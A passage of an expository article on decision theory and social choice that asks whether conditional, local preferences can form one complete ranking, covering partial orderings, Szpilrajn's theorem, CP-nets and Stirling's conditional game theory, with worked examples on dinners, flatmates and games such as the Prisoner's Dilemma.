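# Whether conditional, local preferences can be combined into one complete ranking for a group and for an individual

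## Why optimisation asks for a complete ranking

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, usually assumes that the agent, whether a person, a committee or a machine, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. The agent then chooses the best one available. Few people and fewer groups have such a ranking ready. They mostly have preferences about one or two matters at a time, and many of these depend on how something else turns out. Logicians, economists, computer scientists and engineers have disagreed about whether such preferences can be combined into one complete ranking, for a single person or for a group.

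A dinner shows the problem. A diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. About wine she has no general view: with fish soup she wants white, and with vegetable soup she wants red. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, use this case to introduce a way for computers to store preferences. Two soups and two wines make four possible dinners, which the diner has never ranked. If her liking for fish soup holds whichever wine comes with it, her few statements nevertheless rank all four, and in only one way:

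1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

Her views on wine put the first dinner above the second and the third above the fourth. Her view on soup, with red wine in both glasses, puts the second above the third, which links the two pairs into one ranking. Boutilier and colleagues rightly find this somewhat surprising. The diner never weighed soup against wine, yet the ranking puts fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one.

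### Orderings, local and global

A preference relation compares options two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts with the comparison "at least as good as" and derives the others from it. An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them, ranking them as tied, if each is at least as good as the other.

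Two properties turn such comparisons into a ranking. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A total ordering, which logicians often call a total preorder or a weak ordering, has both properties and may contain ties. A strict total ordering is one without ties. A partial ordering is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared.

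An agent who names no favourite between A and B may rank them as tied or may not have compared them. In a total ordering, if A ties with B and B beats C, then A beats C, but this doesn't follow if A and B are uncompared. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. It would be odd to report that she finds the two exactly equal.

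An ordering is global if it ranks complete outcomes, with every attribute and every agent's action specified. It is local if it covers only some attributes, agents or circumstances. A local ordering can be total within its own range. For example, a diner who is having fish soup may be able to rank the two wines on offer. In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), the engineers Stirling and Moon observe that such an ordering is still partial for the community as a whole, and they propose multiplying local orderings together to produce a global one.

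Local preferences are also less definite than they sound. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat hasn't said how she ranks having both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things she might mean. She might be comparing a dog alone with a cat alone or, if she already owns a cat, a dog and a cat with just the cat. The usual remedy is to read such statements *ceteris paribus*, with everything else equal, but that phrase is ambiguous too. The encyclopedia's *Preference Logic* (2025) mentions a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not when the red is poisoned and the white is not. His proviso could mean that he is comparing only wines that match in every other respect, or that his preference holds only in normal circumstances. Logicians have worked with both readings.

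### What a preference can depend on

The diner's preference about wine depends on another attribute, the soup. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2018) gives a similar case. A shopper likes burgers with buns best, then burgers alone, then nothing, and buns alone least. She wants burgers whether or not there are buns, but she wants buns only if there are burgers. A voter in a city referendum who would hate to pay for a new stadium with no team to play in it has the same ranking, with a professional sports team in place of the burgers and the stadium in place of the buns.

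A preference can also depend on an event nobody involved controls. Someone may prefer a picnic to a film if the afternoon is dry, and the film if it rains. She can choose only the activity, whereas the diner can choose both the soup and the wine. She therefore has to judge how likely rain is, and how bad a wet picnic would be compared with missing a dry one. Decision theorists usually treat each act as a lottery over its consequences and rank acts by their probability-weighted average utility. This requires more information than the order of the consequences.

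Stirling and Moon consider a different case, in which one agent's preferences depend on what another agent prefers. Game theory, the study of decisions that affect one another, lets an agent's best action depend on what the others do, but they object that it leaves out what the others want. Suppose a woman would enjoy a concert only if her friend really wants to hear it. Knowing that her friend will come is not enough, because the friend may be coming out of politeness. The friend's attendance is part of the outcome, and we can treat it as an attribute like the soup, but the friend's enthusiasm is harder to fit into a list of who did what.

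Because of these differences, a method that works for preferences about soup and wine may not work for preferences that depend on rain or on a friend's wishes.

### What choosing the best requires

An option is best on a menu if it is at least as good as every other option there. If an agent cannot compare two options, a menu containing only those two has no best option, because neither is at least as good as the other. To find a best option on every possible menu, an agent must therefore be able to compare every pair of options.

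She must also avoid cycles. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever of the three she chooses, she prefers another, so her preferences give her no guidance. If her preferences are complete and have no ties or cycles, they form a strict total ordering. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she cannot prefer C to A without creating a cycle, so she must prefer A to C.

Maximising a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, also requires ties to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. She can compare any two cups and has no cycle of strict preferences, but no utility function can represent her preferences.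 It would have to give every pair of neighbouring cups the same number, so the first and last cups would also have the same number.

All of this depends on the phrase "every possible menu", and Hansson, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, holds that a single decision requires much less. The standard theory requires more. Its first premise of rational choice, as Stirling and Moon state it, is that a decision maker has a total ordering of all its possible choices under all conditions and, where there are other agents, knows their total orderings too. They call this "a very strong condition". The second premise is that each agent optimises for itself.

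Requiring a complete ranking is a strong demand because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly. Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of outcomes, so *n* attributes give 2^*n* outcomes. These can be strictly ranked in (2^*n*)! ways, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 2^*n*. Lang's *Voting on combinatorial domains* describes a group choosing a common menu: asparagus risotto or foie gras, roast chicken or vegetable curry, and white wine or red. These three choices give eight possible menus, which each member of the group could strictly rank in 40,320 ways.

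| Yes/no attributes | Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes | Strict rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | about 21 trillion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 10^2,640 |

Transitivity supplies many of the answers, so an interviewer would not have to ask about every pair. But no yes/no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. Even an ideal interviewer may therefore need 16 questions to determine a strict ranking of all combinations of three yes/no attributes, and close to 8,800 for ten. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that asking for the whole ranking directly is usually infeasible. Conditional statements require far less information. If the preference on each of ten yes/no attributes depends on at most two others, 40 lines are enough to record every local preference, four for each attribute.

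Ranking each attribute on its own avoids the problem only if preferences about one attribute do not depend on the others, a property called separability. Beveridge and Calaway report a theorem by Hodge and TerHaar that, as the number of yes/no issues grows, the probability that a randomly chosen ranking has no separable group of issues, other than the full set, tends to 1. People do not draw their preferences at random, so this is weak evidence about actual voters. But it does show that separability is a special case, so anyone who relies on it should give a reason to expect it.

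### Filling in the missing comparisons

If agents can supply only some of the comparisons, the rest must come from somewhere else. A completion is a total ordering that keeps every comparison an agent has made and fills in the others. A finite set of strict comparisons has a completion exactly when it contains no cycle.

A finite set of strict comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking exactly when it contains no cycle. If A is above B, B above C and C above A, transitivity would put A above itself, which no strict ordering allows. If there is no cycle, some item must have nothing above it. Otherwise we could keep moving from each item to a better one, and because the set is finite, we would eventually return to an item we had already passed, which would complete a cycle. We can therefore put an unbeaten item at the top, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining items. This produces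 a strict total ordering that respects every original comparison. When several items are unbeaten at the same step, any of them can go first, so there is usually more than one possible ranking.

Three of the dinners are vegetable soup with red wine (R), vegetable soup with white wine (W), and fish soup with red wine (F). If we know only that the diner prefers R to W, three strict rankings fit: F, R, W; R, F, W; and R, W, F. Two more fit if F may tie with R or W. If she also prefers F to R, only F, R, W fits. If she then adds that she prefers W to F, her preferences form a cycle and no ranking fits.

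Infinite sets need a stronger argument. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial ordering, on a set of any size, has a completion. The usual proof shows that any ordering with an uncompared pair can be extended by ranking that pair one way and adding the comparisons that transitivity then requires, so an ordering that cannot be extended further must be complete. For infinite sets in general, the proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so the theorem guarantees that a completion exists but doesn't give a method for finding one.

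*Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general version. It covers comparisons that are free of cycles but not yet transitive, as piecemeal statements tend to be. It also covers ties. A chain of "at least as good as" judgements that returns to its starting point doesn't prevent a complete ranking if every link is a tie, but a single strict preference in the chain does.

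Local statements can determine almost all of a complete ranking, but not all of it. Boutilier and colleagues add a main course to the dinner example. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. She prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and she matches the wine to the soup as before. This gives eight dinners and 28 pairs, and her statements determine her preference in 27 of them. They don't determine whether she prefers meat with her less preferred soup and the less preferred wine for that soup, or fish with her preferred soup and wine. Two complete rankings are consistent with her statements, and they differ only in the order of these two dinners.

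### Existence, uniqueness and ownership

Asking whether local preferences yield a complete ranking combines three separate questions: whether any global ordering fits them, whether only one does, and whether that ordering deserves to be called the agent's or the group's preference.

Strict comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking exactly when they contain no cycles, and whether there is only one such ranking depends on how much the comparisons cover. Neither fact shows whether anyone holds that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes three ways for a ranking to be incomplete. Sometimes the agent already has a complete preference that reflection would uncover. Sometimes she could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Sometimes she cannot fill it at all, as with the pyramids and the panda. A complete ranking can be constructed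 in all three cases, and it is mathematically trivial to place either the pyramids or the panda above the other, but a person who cannot compare them holds neither ranking.

Even a unique ranking can be challenged, because it may depend on an interpretation that the person is entitled to reject. The four dinners fell into a single order on the assumption that the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whichever wine is served. Perhaps she meant only that she prefers fish soup with its proper wine to vegetable soup with its proper wine. Fish soup with white would still be the best dinner, but fish soup with red could rank anywhere relative to the two vegetable dinners, so all three rankings of F, R and W would be possible again.

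It is harder to establish who holds a ranking when it is for a group. Stirling and Moon cite the game theorist Martin Shubik, who warned of an "anthropomorphic trap", confusing what a group chooses with what it prefers. A committee can choose a menu without the committee itself, as distinct from its members, preferring any dish. Stirling and Moon agree that one should not invent a "superplayer" to hold the group's preferences, but they think a group ordering can arise without one. A single diner can at least say whether she recognises a proposed ranking as hers, whereas the members of a committee may give different answers, and somebody then has to decide how to count them.

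## The view that conditional utilities multiply into one ranking

Stirling and Moon get a group ordering without a superplayer by using a rule from probability theory. A forecaster who knows how likely rain is, and how likely a traffic jam is with and without rain, can multiply to find the probability of every combination. Stirling and Moon apply the same rule to preferences. One agent scores her options unconditionally, and another scores his options once for each thing the first agent might want. Stirling and Moon then multiply the scores to give every combination of options a number, and rank the combinations by that number.

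In 2001 they wanted to design artificial agents that could negotiate. They thought that agents built only to maximise their own benefit would be too defensive where cooperation was possible. They were also working on a theory of "good enough" choice, so they gave each agent two scoring functions, one for how well an option serves its goals and one for the resources it would use. Stirling's papers from 2011 onwards drop this split but keep the multiplication.

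### Starting in the middle

With three agents, the rule looks like this:

p(x, y, z) = p(x) × p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

This formula is the chain rule, and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor scores agent 1's options unconditionally. The second scores agent 2's options assuming agent 1 prefers x, and the third scores agent 3's options assuming agent 1 prefers x and agent 2 prefers y.

Each factor is a local ordering. The second, for example, ranks all of agent 2's options supposing that agent 1 prefers x, but it leaves out agent 3. The product covers all the agents, and Stirling and Moon describe it as a global total ordering that emerges from the local ones.

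Any rule that assigns a number to every combination produces a complete ranking, since any two numbers can be compared. Adding the scores would have done this too, so the proposal depends on the reasons for multiplying them, which Stirling and his co-authors supplied later.

The product also gives an ordering for each agent. We score each of agent 2's options by adding up the values of every combination that contains it. These sums are agent 2's marginal, and they rank his options all things considered.

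Stirling and Moon call the whole process "meso-emergence", from the Greek for "middle". Social choice theory usually works from the bottom up, combining complete individual rankings into a group decision. A top-down approach would start with the group's interests and derive what each member should do. Stirling and Moon start with conditional preferences, which belong neither to an isolated individual nor to the whole group. Multiplying the conditional utilities gives a ranking for the group, and summing then gives a ranking for each individual. The theory may therefore have to calculate an agent's own unconditional ranking, which standard theory takes as given.

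Here, interests spread through the group within a single decision, whereas in repeated games cooperation can emerge as players learn about one another over many rounds. The designer still has to choose the conditional functions, and Stirling and Moon say that no general procedure exists for doing so. They advise the designer to decide which local orderings are desirable, factor the joint function so that these orderings appear in it, and delete every dependence that doesn't matter. For example, if agent 1 is indifferent to agent 3's costs, the designer leaves those costs out of agent 1's function.

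### What each agent has to supply

Stirling developed the idea into what he calls conditional game theory. Its starting point, explained in *Conditioning* (Stirling, 2011), is that classical game theory assumes every player arrives with a finished preference ordering, and so has no room for group-level preferences. He calls these orderings categorical and replaces them with conditional ones.

*Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence* (Stirling and Felin, 2013) introduces the theory with a manager and an employee who each choose between two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. The manager ranks the outcomes categorically. The employee makes four rankings, one for each outcome the manager might most want. He can do this without knowing what she actually wants.

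A conjecture is an outcome that we suppose to be someone's favourite. It includes what the other people do, so the theory can handle a woman who would enjoy a concert only if her friend really wants to hear it. If we suppose that her friend's favourite outcome is for both of them to go, she ranks going to the concert highest. If we suppose instead that her friend would rather they both stayed at home, she ranks it lower, even if the friend would come out of politeness.

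Stirling then turns the employee's rankings into numbers. A conditional utility assigns each outcome a number given a conjecture about the people who influence the employee, and Stirling scales these numbers so that none is negative and each set sums to one. He justifies the scaling by noting that ordinary utilities keep their meaning if one adds a constant to all of them or multiplies them all by a positive number. In an earlier paper, *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, however, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) state that their social utilities, unlike classical ones, are not invariant to scale and zero level, and that comparing them between agents is "both natural and desirable".

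After scaling, the utilities look exactly like probabilities, though they measure how strongly an agent favours an outcome and not how likely it is.

An influence network records who influences whom. It has a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to those whose preferences depend on hers. The agents with arrows pointing to a given agent are his parents. The network must be acyclic, so at least one agent has no parents and must supply a categorical utility. Multiplying each agent's utility, given the conjectures of his parents, produces the joint function:

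U(a₁, …, aₙ) = u₁(a₁ | parents of 1) × … × uₙ(aₙ | parents of n)

Here a₁ is the outcome that agent 1 conjectures, a₂ the outcome that agent 2 conjectures, and so on.

### Two flatmates and a party

Suppose two flatmates are planning a party. Agent 1 decides whether to hold it on Friday (a) or Saturday (b), and agent 2 decides whether to cook (c) or order a delivery (d). To keep the arithmetic short, each agent scores only their own two options.

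Agent 1 gives 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b. Agent 2's scores depend on what agent 1 wants. If she wants Friday, he gives 0.55 to c and 0.45 to d. If she wants Saturday, he gives 0.1 to c and 0.9 to d.

| Combination | Calculation | Joint value |
|---|---|---|
| bd: Saturday, delivery | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| ac: Friday, cooking | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 |
| ad: Friday, delivery | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 |
| bc: Saturday, cooking | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

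The flatmates now have a complete ranking of all four parties, though neither compared two whole parties. Agent 2 also has an unconditional ranking of his own options, which he lacked before. His marginal for d is 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63, and for c it is 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37. Agent 1's marginals are still the 0.6 and 0.4 she started with.

The group's best combination is bd. If each flatmate picked their own best option, the one with the higher marginal, they would get ad, which comes third in the group's ranking. Stirling and Felin expect such mismatches. They call the group's best combination a consensus if it consists of each member's best option, and otherwise propose that the members negotiate.

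Agent 2's marginal favours delivery (d) by a wide margin, even though agent 1 prefers Friday and agent 2 prefers to cook (c) if she does. This is because the calculation also counts agent 1's 0.4 for Saturday, and agent 2 cares a great deal about delivery on a Saturday and hardly at all about the food on a Friday. If the 0.4 were the probability that agent 1 wanted Saturday, this would be ordinary averaging. But it represents the strength of her preference for Saturday, her second choice, and it is less obvious that agent 2 should give that weight when he decides what he wants.

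### What the joint function ranks

The flatmates' joint function ranks outcomes because each flatmate scored only his or her own action. In general, each agent's conjecture is a complete outcome, so the joint function ranks combinations of conjectures, one from each agent. The manager and the employee can produce four outcomes, but each might favour any of the four, so their joint function ranks 16 pairs of conjectures. Stirling and Felin call this function the concordant utility and state that it cannot serve directly as a group ordering of outcomes.

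Concordant utility measures controversy, with higher values meaning less of it. Suppose one outcome is best for the first agent and second-best for the other, while a different outcome is worst for the first and best for the other. If both agents conjectured the compromise outcome, they would have little to argue about. If both conjectured the other outcome, the first agent would be backing her own worst result for the other's sake, and Stirling and Felin count this as highly controversial even though the two conjectures agree.

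Low controversy does not imply friendliness either. Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, give the example of a penalty shoot-out in football. The contest works only if the striker and the goalkeeper want opposite results, so their conjectures are concordant when they are opposed.

Stirling and Tummolini's later paper, *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, describes the same function as a measure of coordination. In its example, two people approach a doorway from opposite sides and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. They are best coordinated if both conjecture that everyone keeps left. If one conjectures "both left" and the other "both right", they disagree about the side but agree that they should get past each other, so they are better coordinated than if one of them conjectures a collision.

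Stirling then keeps only the part of each agent's conjecture that concerns her own action, since that is the only action she controls, and sums over everything else. The result is the group utility, which ranks outcomes rather than conjectures. Summing the group utility over all the other agents' actions gives each agent an individual utility for her own options.

Stirling, in *Conditional Game Theory*, gives the example of three people buying a car. The first chooses between a convertible and a sedan, the second between a domestic and a foreign make, and the third between red and green. The first buyer's preferences are categorical, the second's depend on the first's, and the third's depend on both. If all three had views about every feature, and the second and third took account of complete conjectures, describing their preferences would take 8, 64 and 512 numbers respectively, or 584 in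 total. Ordinary categorical utilities would take only 24. But people seldom care about every feature, so Stirling supposes that the first buyer cares about model and make, the second only about make, given what the first wants, and the third only about colour, given the model the first wants and the make the second wants. This reduces the total to 20.

With Stirling's numbers the group utility comes out as follows:

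| Model | Domestic, red | Domestic, green | Foreign, red | Foreign, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| Sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The domestic green convertible comes first in the group's ranking. But taken one at a time, the individual utilities are higher for a foreign make (0.51 to 0.49) and for green (0.574 to 0.426), and tied for the model. Stirling's negotiation procedure, which requires a minimum level of benefit for each person and for the group, selects the foreign green convertible, which is third in the group's ranking. So even here, the complete ranking does not determine the choice by itself.

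Stirling and Felin say the purpose of the group utility is to inform each member about how everyone's actions affect the whole, and they deny that it turns the group into a single decision maker. This keeps Shubik's distinction between what a group chooses and what it prefers, but they go further than he did by speaking of an emergent group preference. A measure of how well people's wishes fit together seems to deserve that name in the doorway example, where fitting together is all that either person wants. It is less clear that it does in the car example, where the members also care about what they end up driving.

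### Why multiply?

Beliefs are not preferences, as Stirling and Felin themselves point out, so the chain rule's success with probabilities is no reason to use it for utilities. They argue for it with what they call the aggregation theorem. According to the theorem, the joint function is the product of the conditional utilities if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Acyclicity: influence runs one way, with no loop by which an agent indirectly influences herself.
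2. Monotonicity: if one agent's utility for something rises and the other's stays the same, the joint value does not fall.
3. Framing invariance: if the same information can be set out in more than one way, for instance with a different agent going first, the joint ordering comes out the same.

Acyclicity keeps the calculation finite but excludes people who influence each other directly. Stirling has since extended the theory to cyclic networks. Monotonicity, which is hard to object to, means that the group ordering may not go against one member's wish if nobody else minds.

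Framing invariance does most of the work, and Stirling and Felin call it "a strong condition". The flatmates show what it involves. We began with agent 1 and made agent 2's scores depend on hers. We could instead begin with agent 2's marginal, 0.37 for c and 0.63 for d, and work out what agent 1's conditional scores would have to be for the joint values to stay as they are. Dividing each joint value by agent 2's marginal gives the answer:

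| If agent 2 wants | Agent 1's score for a (Friday) | Agent 1's score for b (Saturday) |
|---|---|---|
| c (cooking) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| d (delivery) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Agent 1 said only that she preferred Friday. In the reversed version, she prefers Saturday if her flatmate wants a delivery. That may well be true of her, but her original scores don't imply it.

Stirling and Felin reply that the reversed version need only exist in principle, and nobody has to write it down. They say it will exist where there is some reciprocity between the people involved. They admit that the condition fails for a manager who would never take her employee's opinions into account, or for an employee who cannot form preferences over the outcomes. They also point out that the condition is weaker than game theory's normal assumption that nobody's preferences depend on anybody else's, which makes the order in which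 we take people irrelevant. That is true, but the theorem still does not cover people who influence others' preferences and listen to nobody, and such people are common, especially in offices.

The proof depends on a single equation. Suppose a function F combines an agent's utility with the conditional utility of the next agent to join. For three agents, let x be the first agent's utility, y the second's given the first, and z the third's given the other two.

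One way to combine them is to join the first two agents, which gives F(x, y), and then to add the third, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Another is to join the second and third agents first, on the supposition of what the first agent wants. That gives F(y, z), and bringing in the first agent gives F(x, F(y, z)). Both routes use the same information, so framing invariance requires them to agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

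Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. The physicist Richard Cox used it in 1946 to derive the rules of probability from requirements on reasonable belief, and Stirling follows a later presentation of Cox's argument by E. T. Jaynes. Cox showed that if F is differentiable, its general solution has the form

f(F(x, y)) = f(x) × f(y)

for some function f. Taking f to be the identity, which leaves every number as it is, gives F(x, y) = x × y. Applying this repeatedly, one agent at a time, produces the chain rule for a network of any size.

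The converse has a short proof. A product of non-negative numbers never falls when one of its factors rises, so monotonicity holds. Grouping the factors differently doesn't change the product, so the two routes give the same result.

The associativity equation alone does not single out multiplication, because other choices of f also satisfy it. For example, addition satisfies it when f is an exponential. Deriving the product also requires scaling the utilities to sum to one, so the theorem supports multiplication only to the extent that this scaling is justified.

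Stirling and his co-authors have defended the rule in different ways. Archibald and colleagues did not require acyclicity but did require "social coherence", which means that no part of a society should have to sacrifice its own welfare in every situation for the benefit of the whole. Stirling and Tummolini rely on an analogy with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams for reasoning about probabilities. They also make a similar argument that multiplication protects each agent from permanent subjugation, modelled on the Dutch book argument about bets that are sure to lose.

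### The Ultimatum game as an illustration

Stirling and Felin apply the theory to a miniature version of the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer can offer a responder either a high or a low share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would make the low offer and accept it, but in experiments many people refuse offers they consider unfair.

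The model gives the proposer a number between 0 and 1 for intemperance, or greed, and the responder one for indignation, or readiness to take offence. The full theory would require the proposer to score four outcomes and the responder to give 16 conditional scores. Stirling and Felin simplify by letting each player score only his or her own two actions, as the flatmates did.

Suppose the proposer gives the low offer a utility of 0.7 and the high offer 0.3. The responder would certainly accept a high offer, but if he supposes that the proposer favours the low one, he gives refusal 0.6 and acceptance 0.4. Multiplying these utilities gives a joint value of 0.42 for a low offer that is refused, 0.3 for a high offer that is accepted, and 0.28 for a low offer that is accepted. The group ranking therefore puts a refused low offer first, which leaves both players with nothing, even though the individual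 utilities favour a low offer and, by 0.58 to 0.42, acceptance.

This makes sense if the group utility measures how well the players' attitudes fit together, because a proposer's greed and a responder's indignation do fit together to produce a quarrel. It makes much less sense as a measure of what is good for the two players, so "maximum group welfare", Stirling and Felin's name for the top-ranked outcome, is an unfortunate label.

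Stirling and Felin chart whether the group's best outcome coincides with what is best for each player at different levels of greed and indignation. The chart only illustrates the model, since nobody played the game and they did not estimate either level from anyone's behaviour. Archibald and colleagues, who had modelled the game with an earlier version of the theory, report that their results are consistent with the experimental data that standard analysis fails to explain. This supports the theory only slightly, because a model that includes indignation will naturally allow for refusals. A stronger test would measure a person's indignation in one setting and use it to predict what that person does in another.

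### Conditional games and team agency

Hofmeyr and Ross make a broader case for the theory. Economists have long puzzled over a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players separately choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory does not fully explain why. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing her choice alone. High is the better choice only for someone who expects the other player to choose it too.

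The economist Michael Bacharach proposed that people solve the problem by team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination for the team, and does her part. Hofmeyr and Ross agree that people often act as members of a team but doubt that they usually reason their way to it. Children as young as 14 months help adults who seem to be struggling with a task, without being offered a reward. Adults unthinkingly copy people they admire. Hofmeyr and Ross therefore want an account of team agency that covers both deliberate and unreflective cases, and argue that conditional games provide one.

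In their version of Hi-Lo, the first player divides her utility between "both High" and "both Low", with more on "both High". If the second player supposes that she wants one of these outcomes, he puts all of his own utility on it. The chain rule then makes "both High" the best outcome for the group and High the best action for each player, so "both High" is a consensus. "Both Low" is still an equilibrium, but the extra requirement that the group's ranking and the individual rankings agree rules it out.

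This works, but much of the result is already in the assumptions. A second player who wants whatever the first player wants is already a good team member, and the model does not explain how he became one. Hofmeyr and Ross would probably accept this, since they leave the mechanisms of team formation to psychology and need game theory only to represent the outcome.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Hofmeyr and Ross give each player a cooperation index and an exploitation index. In their main example, the first player is a cooperator, with 0.6 on mutual cooperation, 0.3 on exploiting her partner and 0.1 on mutual defection. The second player has 0.3 for cooperation and 0.6 for exploitation, but his preferences depend on hers. If he supposes that she wants mutual cooperation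 or mutual defection, he wants the same. His own indices apply only if he supposes that she wants exactly one of them to cooperate.

| Outcome | Group utility |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.60 |
| Both defect | 0.31 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0.09 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 |

The second player's individual utility is 0.69 for cooperating and 0.31 for defecting. Her influence leads a would-be exploiter to cooperate, and mutual cooperation is both a Nash equilibrium and a consensus.

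Hofmeyr and Ross claim that mutual cooperation is a consensus whenever both players' cooperation indices exceed their exploitation indices. Their formulas do not support this. If both players have a cooperation index of 0.4 and an exploitation index of 0.35, the group utility is 0.4 for mutual cooperation and 0.46 for mutual defection, and the first player's individual utility is 0.4 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it is a consensus only if the first player is more strongly committed to cooperating.

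Hofmeyr and Ross also take up an old objection, from the game theorist Ken Binmore, to all attempts to rescue cooperation in this game. If the payoffs include everything the players care about, defection is the only reasonable prediction. If they leave something out, such as a concern for what the other player wants, the players were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofmeyr and Ross accept the logic and say that the play their model predicts would look, in conventional terms, like an Assurance game, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. They answer that several models can apply to one situation, and that a conditional game shows how people who would have defected as strangers come to cooperate once one of them influences the other. This seems a reasonable defence of the theory as a way of describing social influence, but it gives no independent reason to think that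 the influence works by multiplication.

### Extensions and evidence

More recently, Ross, Stirling and Tummolini have applied the theory to social norms. Their *Strategic Theory of Norms for Empirical Applications in Political Science* (2023) uses a trust game with several players to model norms that survive although many people have come to dislike them, because the norms themselves discourage people from saying so. In *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (2024), they simulate a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. They run it once with an existing model that treats the players' preferences as fixed and once with a conditional model in which people shape one another's preferences. They call the simulation "a formal proof-of-concept" and say they are not offering an empirical theory of how norms change.

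Lerique (2022), in *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, suggests a laboratory task that might help test the theory. Two people each move a marker along an invisible line and feel a vibration whenever it touches the partner's marker, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements at a distance. Each must click on the partner's marker. In the original experiment, participants could not individually tell the marker from the shadow, yet they clicked on the marker more often. When the two markers meet, both people feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting, whereas someone touching a shadow gets no such response.

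Lerique argues that newer versions of the task, in which pairs compete as teams, have the structure of an Assurance game. Conditional game theory, team reasoning and theories that locate rationality in bodily interaction could then be rival explanations of the same results. He thinks conditional game theory and team reasoning can both account for the cooperation, so the task as it stands would not distinguish between them or show that preferences combine by multiplication.

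A direct test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could ask pairs of people for their conditional scores, multiply them, and see whether the second person's marginal matches what he says he wants after learning the first person's scores. Repeating the questions in the opposite order would test framing invariance. In the flatmates example, the theory predicts that agent 1, who prefers Friday, will change her mind when she hears that agent 2 wants a delivery.

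Such a test matters less if the agents are artificial. Stirling observes that social scientists use game theory to explain existing behaviour, whereas engineers use it to create behaviour. An engineer can build agents that satisfy framing invariance and combine their preferences by the chain rule, so the joint ranking will describe them correctly. Nobody designs people's preferences this way, so for people the theorem's three conditions are assumptions that might be false.

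## The view that conditional preferences give a consistent but often partial order

Philosophers and computer scientists have another, non-numerical way to combine conditional preferences. They read each preference as a comparison between outcomes that differ in only one respect, link these comparisons by transitivity, and leave open any comparison that doesn't follow. This method often gives only a partial ordering, whereas Stirling's product always ranks everything. But every comparison in the partial ordering follows from what the person said, if we have interpreted her correctly.

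### Everything else being equal

Halldén began the formal study of such statements in 1957, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a logic of preference in 1963. Boutilier and colleagues take their guiding example from Hansson. While choosing a table for the living room, he told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He was comparing only tables of much the same height, wood, finish and price, so he didn't mean that every round table was better than every square one. Hansson thinks that most of the preferences people express or act on are like this.

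A preference that holds only when everything else is equal is easy to state but fairly weak. Suppose a buyer prefers round tables to square ones and oak to pine, in each case with everything else equal. She therefore likes a round oak table best and a square pine one least. But these preferences don't determine whether she would rather have a round pine table or a square oak one, because she hasn't said how much shape matters to her compared with wood.

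In the early 1990s, Doyle and Wellman developed a logic for such statements in artificial intelligence. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) added a compact way to store them, the conditional preference network, or CP-net. Their 2004 paper gives the fuller theory.

### Tables and improving changes

A CP-net consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has a point for each attribute, with an arrow to it from every attribute that affects the person's preference about it. As in Stirling's networks, these are its parents, although here the points are attributes and not agents. Each attribute also has a table, which ranks its values once for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose one line of a table ranks x above x′ when the parents have the values u. This line means that, for every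 way y of setting the remaining attributes,

(u, x, y) ≻ (u, x′, y)

where ≻ means "is strictly better than". A ranking of complete outcomes fits the CP-net if it agrees with all these comparisons, and the CP-net is consistent if at least one ranking fits it.

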